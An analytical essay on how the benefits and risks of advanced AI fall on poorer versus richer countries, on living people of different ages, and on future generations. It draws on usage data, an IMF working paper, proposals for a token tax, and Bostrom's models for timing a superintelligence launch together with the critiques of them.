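The gap is widening in percentage points, as reports on these figures emphasise, but use grew by about 5 percent in both groups, so the North's relative lead hardly changed. This fits Anthropic's data on its own model, Claude. *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the company's researchers saw no sign that the countries using Claude least were catching up or that the heaviest users were extending their lead.

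Most users live in the Global South. For the three averages to be consistent, the North must have about a fifth of the world's working-age people, which gives the South about two-thirds of all AI users. (The South must include China for this to work.)

Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised device data, adjusted for market share, internet access and population. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* notes that the figures leave out some newer AI services, and wider coverage in the next report should raise China's rate in particular. The measure also counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

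The differences are much larger in Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. In 2025, Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria per working-age person.

Income seems to explain much of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person had 0.7 percent higher use on average. If that holds across the range, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much, but the poorer country would use it about twice as much per dollar of income. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the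 world's population lives. The United States is also an exception, since it has most of the leading developers but ranked only 21st in Microsoft's first-quarter figures, at 31.3 percent.

### What the saved time is worth

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, comes closest to putting a dollar value on these differences. Fan and Nguyen used samples of about a million Claude conversations each, taken at intervals between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software matched each conversation to a work task and estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. The estimated saving was about 3.2 hours per conversation for modifying software, for example, and 0.3 hours for answering a customer's question. Fan and Nguyen valued the saved hours at local wages and scaled up the result to cover other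 companies' AI tools.

One estimate, based only on conversations on Claude's consumer website, is that AI saves $2.7 trillion of labour a year in 86 countries, or 3.4 percent of their combined output. Under other assumptions about Claude's market share, the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. These figures measure the cost of the time saved, which may differ greatly from the extra output, and do not account for jobs lost. They also exclude China, where Anthropic does not operate.

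Low-income countries contribute a disproportionately small part of this total, partly because an hour saved there is worth less in wages. Suppose a teacher earning $35 an hour in the United States and one earning $2 an hour in Tanzania both use Claude to help students with coursework, and each saves about 2.5 hours. The method records $88 for the first teacher and $5 for the second, although both gain the same amount of time to spend with their students or families.

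The other reason is that few kinds of workers in poor countries use AI. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is zero when use favors neither well-paid nor badly paid occupations and approaches one when all use is in the best-paid occupations. The index is 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania. Under the usual definition of such an index, a country would score 0.98 if the best-paid 2 percent of workers accounted for all AI use. Most Tanzanians work in farming, services or manual jobs and hardly appear in the data.

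This may be changing, as the index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. But Claude has attracted an unusual number of programmers, and the fall may partly reflect Anthropic finding a broader set of customers. The index was more likely to fall in countries where English is an official language, which puts many poor countries at a disadvantage.

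### What a free account gives a poor user

Even when a chatbot is free, a user needs electricity, a phone or computer, an internet connection and enough education to ask a useful question and judge the answer. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little online text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

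Better models can remove the language barrier, but not the lack of electricity. Microsoft's first-quarter report attributes rapid growth in Asia partly to models that work better in Asian languages, with South Korea, Thailand and Japan gaining the most. South Korea and Japan are rich countries, but speakers of Malawi's languages could benefit in the same way if developers had enough text in those languages and enough reason to improve the models.

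For people who can get online, free access can be very valuable. Anthropic's *Economic Index January 2026 Report* (2026) found that coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than anywhere else. A student whose school has no physics teacher can get physics explained to her for free. If she earns more as a result, it will be years later, so an estimate of hours saved this year does not include those earnings.

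Free accounts usually come with weaker models and limits on use. This difference matters more as AI does longer tasks, because a company can pay for hundreds of AI agents to work all day, while a student on a free account may have a daily message limit. Irwin and colleagues cite research on "agentic inequality", which covers differences in whether people have agents, how good those agents are and how many each person can run. Local businesses that build on a foreign model can also pay more to process the same sentence, because developers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and some languages need more tokens than others.

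### A tax where people use AI

Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax AI use where it happens, so that countries without AI developers also collect revenue. A token tax would add a percentage to what a customer pays for a model's output. At 10 percent, the AI company would owe the customer's government 10 cents on each dollar. Moving profits to a low-tax country would not reduce the tax, because it depends on sales.

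Developers could understate how many tokens they sell, so the proposal would have the cloud companies that run the models check the count. A cloud company would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's internal workings. This could be awkward for a poor country, whose tax office would depend on a foreign cloud company to check a foreign developer. The method also does not yet work for models that people run on their own machines.

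The revenue could be small. If a country has 10 million users, of whom 2 percent pay $100 a year each, a 10 percent tax raises $2 million, or 20 cents per user. Free users would contribute nothing because they have no bill to tax. To avoid discouraging investment, the proposal also exempts sales to businesses that use AI to make something else, which would reduce the revenue further.

It is also uncertain who would bear the tax. If developers raised their prices by 10 percent, local customers would pay all of it, and the country would gain only the ability to spend local customers' money differently. Irwin and colleagues call for research on this. They also acknowledge the objections that the tax could discourage innovation and that the countries with the leading developers could block it. The tax rate would be the same for harmless and dangerous conversations, so developers would have no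 particular reason to hold back a dangerous model.

Poorer countries gain less in dollars, use AI less per person, and receive very little of the profit. But they have most of the world's users, and a $50 gain can be worth more to someone who earns $1,000 a year than a $1,500 gain is to someone who earns $80,000. It is still unknown whether poorer countries gain less in well-being.

### Extinction and pandemics

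If an AI disaster killed everyone, a farmer in Malawi and an engineer in California would suffer the same loss. More than 80 percent of the dead would be from outside high-income countries, because that is where most people live. A calculation in dollars can hide this, because economists usually value a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it. That amount rises with income, so the farmer's death would be valued at a small fraction of the engineer's.

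A release can be a bad deal for some people even if it exposes everyone to the same risk. If it raises everyone's risk of death by the same tiny amount, but earns an engineer a fortune in shares and gives a farmer a slightly better weather forecast, the farmer gets much less in return for her risk.

A pandemic started with the help of AI would probably do more harm in countries with weak health systems, but COVID-19 death rates did not rise steadily from rich countries to poor ones. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, in its first two years. Lower-middle-income countries such as India had 53 percent of these deaths and a little over 40 percent of the world's people. High-income countries had 15 percent of the deaths, about the same as their share of the population. The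 poorest countries had 4 percent, roughly half their share of the population.

Age explains much of that last figure, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people and the poorest countries have young populations. Many of these countries also register only a small share of their deaths, so the estimates are rough. A disease that killed the young as easily as the old would remove this protection. Vaccines reached richer countries sooner. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly a tenth in low-income countries. In a deadlier pandemic, a delay like that could determine where most of the deaths occurred.

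Distrust can make a medical response fail even when supplies arrive. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe people refusing treatment and attacking health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, after false stories about the disease spread. The researchers worry that AI makes such stories easier to produce. AI could therefore help to start an epidemic and also make it harder to stop.

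### The attack on small Indian banks

Rich countries would probably lose the most dollars to a cyberattack because they have more money and more machines to disrupt. Poorer countries may find it harder to recover. Adrian and colleagues explain that banks in poorer countries run much of the same software as banks elsewhere but have fewer security staff, weaker supervision and less access to the best defensive tools. These banks also buy more of their specialised software from small suppliers, which can take longer to fix flaws. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike, a security company, which found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the network. At that speed, a bank with nobody on duty at night would not notice an attack in time to stop it spreading.

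Specialised software also offers some protection, because AI is less effective at attacking unusual systems. And a family that keeps its savings in cash loses little directly when the banks' computers fail.

In July 2024, a ransomware attack on a provider to small Indian banks left customers of nearly 300 institutions unable to make digital payments or withdraw cash, according to FinDev Gateway. The attack predates the models discussed here, and there is no suggestion that AI played a part in it. But many banks depended on one company, and AI could help attackers exploit that sort of weakness more often.

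No financial losses were reported, which roughly means that the money was still in the accounts when the systems came back, but customers could still have lost income. Suppose each of the 300 institutions had 10,000 customers, and a tenth of them lost a day's earnings of $4 because they couldn't pay a supplier or collect a payment. The total loss would be $1.2 million. The same outage among people who earn $150 a day would cost $45 million. Each person would lose a day's earnings in both cases, but the Indian customers would be less likely to have savings and more likely to borrow at a high rate or go without medicine.

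Help allocated by dollar figures would therefore go to the richer country. Courts would also favor the richer country, since compensation for lost earnings depends on how much the victim earned. An Indian customer with a $4 claim would not sue the provider, let alone an American developer whose model had helped the attacker.

### Surveillance, disinformation and exclusion

Many of the dangers that concern authors from Africa and elsewhere in the Global South are less sudden. Segun and colleagues argue that AI's risks are no less urgent in Africa than elsewhere, even though fewer people use it there, and may be more severe because of existing weaknesses. They cite facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda, which activists fear governments will use against opponents. They also report that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections,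 and that OpenAI banned accounts using ChatGPT to write political comments about Ghana's presidential election. These cases show that misuse is happening, but not that it is worse than in richer countries or that it changed an election result.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that the surveillance tools companies export to Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America are not large language models and need far less computing power. Holding back a frontier model would therefore do little about these tools, and a safety policy that concentrates on the most powerful models can miss the AI systems that already harm people in these regions.

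Another danger is that AI systems make decisions about people they have no information on. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that many people in the Global South are more at risk in the near term of being excluded from the economy than of being replaced by a machine. A street trader may run a sound business but have no tax returns, payment history or audited accounts. An automated credit system may refuse her a loan because it cannot check her income. Without the loan she makes fewer recorded sales, which makes the next refusal more likely. An automated insurer or buyer could exclude her in the same way.

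Lechuga López and Lara expect wealthy, well-connected people in poor countries to escape this. Fan and Nguyen's figures for Tanzania fit that view, since nearly all the measured benefit there goes to professionals. But *The Invisibility Hypothesis* is a short theoretical paper that does not test whether automated lenders exclude more people than human ones. Mobile phone records could give lenders information about some traders for the first time.

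Poorer countries are thus probably more exposed than richer ones to a pandemic and to a long recovery from a cyberattack, no more exposed to extinction, and less exposed to large financial losses. The claim that others bear the missed dangers therefore holds for only some disasters.

### What needless delay costs poorer countries

The same weaknesses can make caution expensive. In a town with ten doctors, a medical chatbot gives people a second opinion. In a district with none, it may give them the only opinion they can get. Fan and Nguyen review experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. In one, an AI assistant raised productivity in a customer-service centre by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced staff. If a similar pattern held between countries, people with the least access to expertise would lose the most from a needless delay. (Some philosophers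 go further and argue that the worst-off should generally prefer speed.)

People in the South use AI less, which weakens the case that delays harm them more. Microsoft's latest figures show that 28.8 percent of working-age people in the North use AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the South, so the average Southerner loses more from a delay only if each Southern user would gain at least 1.8 times as much from the new model as each Northern user. That is easy to believe if gains are measured in well-being, but hard to believe if they are measured in dollars. A health worker whose clinic has no electricity loses nothing from a delay because they couldn't use the new model anyway, and one who can still use last year's free model loses only the improvement.

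Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that safety requirements should not unduly constrain the use of AI to reduce poverty. The difficulty is deciding which constraints are undue. A rule is clearly a false alarm if it keeps an AI farming adviser off the market because of a risk that only a much more powerful model poses. But delaying a model that could help someone start a pandemic protects poorer countries too, perhaps more than anyone else.

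Gupta and Reddie object more strongly, arguing that American policy treats computing power as a measure of danger and that in the Global South this amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Their main example is a US rule of January 2025 that gave close allies easy access to advanced chips, denied them to hostile countries and set quotas for most of the rest. A country with a small quota would have found it harder to build its own models and would have had to rent American ones. The rule sorted countries by their alliances and their place in the supply chain, which Gupta and Reddie think have little to do with the danger of what a country might build.

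They are right that a quota is a crude measure of danger. But the US government said within four months that it would withdraw the rule, and it later allowed sales of advanced chips to approved customers in China. The paper doesn't estimate how much development the controls prevented. Also, not all rules based on computing power affect poor countries directly. President Biden's 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a start-up in Nairobi could afford.

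The argument also applies less well to a developer that withholds its own model. Releasing a model that runs on American servers leaves foreign users just as dependent on an American company, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered when the US government cut off Fable 5. Publishing the model for anyone to download would end that dependence, but it is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse, and the countries with the weakest defences would have to live with the consequences.

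### Who has a say

People in poorer countries have very little influence over these choices. The developers make them under American or Chinese law, and most of the public bodies that test advanced models belong to rich countries. In 2025 Segun and colleagues listed AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, but none in Africa. They also found that only 26.8 percent of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. So the lack of influence is partly due to inaction by governments at home, though those short of money and specialists are limited in what they can do.

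They propose five steps:

- a policy approach that starts from the human rights of the people most vulnerable to harm
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union

The language tests could affect release decisions soonest. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa or Amharic, and a developer that has never tested those languages will not know. If African researchers found such a flaw, the developer would have a reason to fix it that isn't limited to Africa, because an attacker in any country can translate a request. But an institute could only advise. Anthropic reportedly left Britain's testing body, one of the best known in the world, out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

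Blomquist and colleagues describe the same imbalance between governments. Because a few states host the leading developers, cooperation on safety tends to involve only those states. They could protect everyone by acting in their own interest, as a country that stops an epidemic at home also protects its neighbours. This works for dangers that the powerful states share, such as extinction, but self-interest gives them much less reason to worry about election disinformation in Ghana or a payments failure in rural India.

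Opinion surveys give a rough idea of what people might want if they had more influence. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in Indonesia agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in countries like Indonesia are more urban and educated than the general population, so they probably resemble the professionals who already benefit from AI. The question was also about ordinary products, and someone may like a translation app without wanting a developer to accept a 1 percent chance of disaster.

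News coverage offers less direct evidence. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to extract 47,731 descriptions of harm from 16,312 articles published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Societal risks were the most common kind, followed by legal and rights-related risks, while existential risks were among the least common. The articles were all in English, so the study missed what most people in many of these countries read. Coverage also reflects what editors choose to publish, which is a poor substitute for asking readers for their views.

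The third part of the claim has the clearest support, because no poor country can stop or require the release of a leading model. But giving these countries more influence would not necessarily make developers more cautious. Judging by the Indonesian answers, some of their governments might press for faster release and wider access, and ask for help with electricity, vaccines and bank security before asking for a delay.

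## Which living people gain from speed and which from delay

A government that pressed developers to release AI faster would serve some citizens better than others. A patient with two years to live needs a cure soon, while a healthy teenager can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom has worked out what such differences imply for the timing of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. His models include only people alive today.

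### Launching now or never

The simplest of his models has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. But the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, so it raises life expectancy only if

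(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

This comparison is between now and never, which aren't the only options. The limit also depends heavily on the size of the gain. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33 percent if success added only 20 years to the average life. The table applies his formula to two more people, a 75-year-old with 12 years left and a 15-year-old with 65, and to a system that adds one month to each life.

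| If the launch succeeds | 75-year-old's limit | Average person's limit | 15-year-old's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has 1,400 years left | 99.1% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Each person gains 20 years | 62.5% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| Each person gains one month | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For a gain of 1,400 years, all three people should accept almost any risk. For smaller gains they should accept much less, though the older woman, who has less to lose, can accept several times as much risk as the teenager. An ordinary release is far closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

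### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Ordinary causes kill one person in 40 each year, and the risk of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose that the risk is 50 percent now and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait costs only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year achieves less and costs more, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

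(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The result is 19 percent, and the risk would fall to that level after 9.4 years.

If the risk fell by half each year, they should hold out until it was 3.4 percent, but that would take only 3.9 years. If it fell by just 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately at any risk below 69 percent, because waiting would achieve so little. (One entry in the published results is a slip. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

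Bostrom then changes how much future years count. These are his best waiting times when the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| What people value | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
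| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting at 3 percent means that a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and years centuries away count for almost nothing. The 1,400 years are then worth only 1.8 times as much as the 40, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to 44. Discounting can also delay the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

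Diminishing value means the tenth century of someone's life matters less to them than the first. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics under which doubling a person's years raises the total value of those years by about 67 percent. This lengthens the waits slightly. In the last row, people who start from a 50 percent risk still launch at a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

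The 2.5 percent annual death rate in these models is too high for short delays. At that rate, over 500,000 people would die each day, but Bostrom's own figure is 170,000, or about 0.76 percent of people a year. The 2.5 percent is right as an average over the rest of everyone's life, but most of those deaths are decades away. Using 0.76 percent instead lengthens the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be a little shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. A 5 percent risk would still justify an immediate launch, so the correction matters most for moderate risks.

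### A pause just before release

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year during that time. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, before progress slows again.

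If the risk starts at 50 percent, it will be about 39 percent when the system is ready. A pause of 1.3 years then reduces it to 20 percent, and any longer pause does more harm than good. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should skip the five years of building if they could, but still pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready.

His argument for speed is mostly about building the system. He wants developers to be slower about releasing a finished one, which is the step this debate is about. He thinks the least harmful pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a developer that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose first place.

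Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. If the death rate had already fallen to that of healthy 20-year-olds by the time the system was ready, the best pause in the same scenario would be 6.3 years. Bostrom treats this as a side case and does not estimate how likely it is.

### A 75-year-old and a 15-year-old

An average hides the people for whom ten years is a lifetime. Suppose that a 75-year-old and a 15-year-old face the same choice between launching now, with a 10 percent risk of universal death, and launching in ten years, when the risk will be lower. The example makes these assumptions:

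- The 75-year-old has a 60 percent chance of surviving the ten years, and the 15-year-old has a 99 percent chance.
- Anyone who dies during the wait does so halfway through it, on average.
- A successful launch gives everyone still alive another 1,400 years on average, whatever their age.
- All years count equally, and neither person considers anyone else's.

| Expected years of life | Launch now, 10% risk | Launch in ten years, 5% risk | Launch in ten years, no risk |
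|---|---|---|---|
| 75-year-old | 1,260 | 806 | 848 |
| 15-year-old | 1,260 | 1,327 | 1,396 |

The 75-year-old has a 40 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait, so she should prefer launching now, at any present risk up to 39 percent, even to a perfectly safe launch in ten years. The 15-year-old should wait if the delay will bring the risk below 9.8 percent.

With a 5 percent risk in ten years, the 75-year-old woman loses 454 expected years from delay, while the teenager gains only 67. Waiting would increase their combined expected years only if there were at least seven teenagers for every 75-year-old.

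On the same assumptions, everyone with more than a 94 percent chance of surviving the decade gains from waiting. That includes most people under 50, and half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, so a clear majority gains from delay. But about 8 percent of people now alive will die within ten years, and they lose so much from waiting that launching now still gives a higher average, 1,260 life-years compared with 1,233.

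### Priority to the worst-off

According to Bostrom, people who are sick, poor or miserable are in much the same position as the 75-year-old. They have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the sick can't wait for better odds. People who are young, healthy and comfortable should want a later date.

Many philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Given these conflicts of interest, prioritarianism shortens the best delay. If the 75-year-old's years counted double in the example, it would take 14 teenagers' interests to outweigh hers.

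The 75-year-old has fewer years ahead but has already lived longer, so it is debatable whether she is the worse-off of the two. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. He prefers to compare whole lifespans, and estimates that in rich countries people now around 80 will have the shortest, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. That comparison also favours speed, although he is unsure about poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

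Another view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little. This view reverses the argument. A 15-year-old has 55 years left until she is 70, and without a launch she might expect to live 52 of them. A launch with a 10 percent risk of killing her would reduce that to at most 49.5, so she would lose by it unless it also made those years much better. The old would have little at stake either way.

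Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to us mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life after 80 is worth living, but it provides little evidence about whether people would value life after 800.

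Poor countries complicate the argument because their populations are young, and young people have more time to wait. Bostrom replies that people there still die sooner. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and a smaller gap remains when he compares how many years living people have left.

### A risk to everyone or certain death for some

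Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the risk of everyone dying can also be read as the share of humanity expected to die, which has drawn a serious objection. In the simplest model, this means that a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the second option monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody alive.

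He answered that the simplest model covers only life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery is also unfair in a way that a shared fate is not, because some people die so that others can live for centuries.

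The first reply is fair, but the objection also applies to the later models. A launch with a 20 percent risk of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths as killing 1.6 billion people. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a developer that knowingly takes that risk is doing more than allowing deaths to happen.

### Children, consent and the survival of the world

The models count years of life and their quality. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. People alive today have these wishes, so a person-affecting view could include them.

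Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for children is roughly balanced by concern for parents, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake and he may want an earlier one for hers. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He conceded that the wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has put off and may never do.

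That wish could change the results considerably. Suppose that people would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make the world's survival more likely. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would live longest on average (910 years) by launching after 9.4 years, when the risk would be 19 percent. If they accepted 819 years, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be 6 percent. Much of the loss would fall on old people, many of whom would die in the extra decade.

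In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the calculation resembles what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he offers no survey, but the opposite assumption has no survey behind it either. He also calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions without having to defend them. Bostrom says that the person-affecting view is only one part of a sensible ethics and that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

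Häggström's main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision, and he argued that working out the odds is useful whoever ought to decide.

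That is true, but the comparison fails because each heart patient can decide separately whether to have the operation. Launching when the 75-year-old wants would expose the 15-year-old to the same 10 percent risk, and waiting as long as he wants would probably deprive her of centuries of life. In that example, a majority voting for their own interests would choose to wait, so Häggström's condition would protect the young but harm the old.

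### Whether the gains would reach the poor

All of these figures assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the treatments. COVID-19 vaccines set a discouraging precedent, reaching most people in poor countries much later than in rich ones. A poor person would face the full risk of the launch whether or not she ever got the treatments.

Suppose she has 40 years left and only a 10 percent chance of being treated, rather than a guarantee. If treatment gives her 1,400 years, her limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 77 percent, which is still very high. But if it gives her 20 extra years, her limit falls from 33 percent to 5 percent. Doubts about access therefore matter much more if superintelligence extends life by far less than Bostrom assumes. They also weaken the argument from priority to the worst-off, since someone who is old, sick and poor needs treatment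 most urgently and may be the last to get it.

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that those who carry out a successful launch might gain exceptional profits and glory. His results give many living outsiders a reason to want speed, but because he leaves both questions outside the paper's scope, the results cannot show whether the date that suits a developer's shareholders would suit anyone else.

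The age and health of the people who decide could matter too. Bostrom worries that if they are always fairly young and healthy, each new group might have its own reasons to postpone the launch, and it would never happen. An earlier study of the same trade-off, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, raises the opposite worry, that the people who decide might accept too much risk. It found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer. If a developer's leaders would launch at any risk below 20 percent, a technique that cut the risk from 30 percent to 15 would lead them to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

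## What future generations lose from catastrophe and from slower progress

The timing models of superintelligence include only people alive today, so they leave out nearly everyone who might ever live. Whether future generations suffer from developers' worst mistakes, as critics claim, depends first on whether anyone survives those mistakes.

If people survive, later generations inherit the damage. If a catastrophe sets the world economy back 20 years and growth then resumes at 2 percent a year, consumption will be about a third lower at every later date than it would have been, unless the recovery is unusually fast. Other damage might be harder to repair, such as a new disease that keeps circulating or a dictatorship that uses AI to prevent any revolt.

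If nobody survives, no later generation exists to bear a loss. On the person-affecting view behind those models, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people. On an impersonal view, the loss of the lives that would have followed also counts. Many people find this view natural when they imagine humanity ending because everyone happily stops having children, since something still seems to have been lost. But it also seems to imply that a couple who decide against a third child have caused a loss, which few people believe. Broome argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that governments should not ignore how their policies affect the number of people who will live.

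### Different choices, different people

Even when a catastrophe leaves survivors, describing it as a harm to future people is harder than it looks. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a child at a different time, they would have had someone else.

In one of Derek Parfit's cases, a community chooses between two energy policies. The risky one raises living standards for a century or two but leaves buried nuclear waste, which kills thousands of people many centuries later. The policy also affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. The victims therefore can't say the community made them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living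 until the disaster.

A widely used AI model would change who exists in the same way, and probably faster, because it would alter the daily routines of hundreds of millions of people. If its release led to a catastrophe in 2200, the victims would owe their existence partly to that release, so on this argument they could not complain that it had harmed them. Nor could people in a world that grew more slowly complain that caution had made them poorer, because without it different, richer people would have lived instead. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives almost no weight to the distant future on either side of the debate, though it still covers children already conceived and anyone who will be born whatever the developer does.

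Few philosophers accept that the risky policy is therefore harmless. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* lists several replies, including that an act can be wrong because of the agent's reasons and attitudes, even if it is worse for nobody. Parfit wanted people to keep caring about the remote effects of policy and even wrote that he was "tempted to suppress the argument", according to *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*. The simplest reply, which the calculations below use, is that a future with a catastrophe is worse than one without, whoever lives in it.

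### Ten trillion lives a second

On the impersonal view, delay seems to cause an enormous loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each supporting 10 billion people, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion possible lives. For simulated minds running on computers, he estimated a loss of around 10²⁹ lives a second.

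These numbers seem to demand the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Extinction would cost all of those lives, and galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster could support life for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of the total. Raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point is worth at least as much. He concluded that a utilitarian should try to make technological development as safe as possible, even if that makes it much slower. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would cost instead of what delay would cost, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.)

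This comparison depends on how long the good future would last. The number of lives per second doesn't affect it, because it multiplies both sides. If humanity had only 1,000 good years ahead, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 years. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that happy lives far in the future count about as much as happy lives now. He thought speed mattered much more for someone who cares only about existing people, a view he took up again in 2026.

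### What a one-year delay costs at ordinary growth

The argument does not need other galaxies. Suppose that consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year forever, and that a year's delay in technology holds the whole economy back by a year. Consumption is then about 2 percent lower at every later date. If welfare is proportional to consumption, the future as a whole gains from the delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about two percentage points. (The exact threshold is 2 percent of humanity's chance of survival, so if that chance is only 50 percent, one point is enough.)

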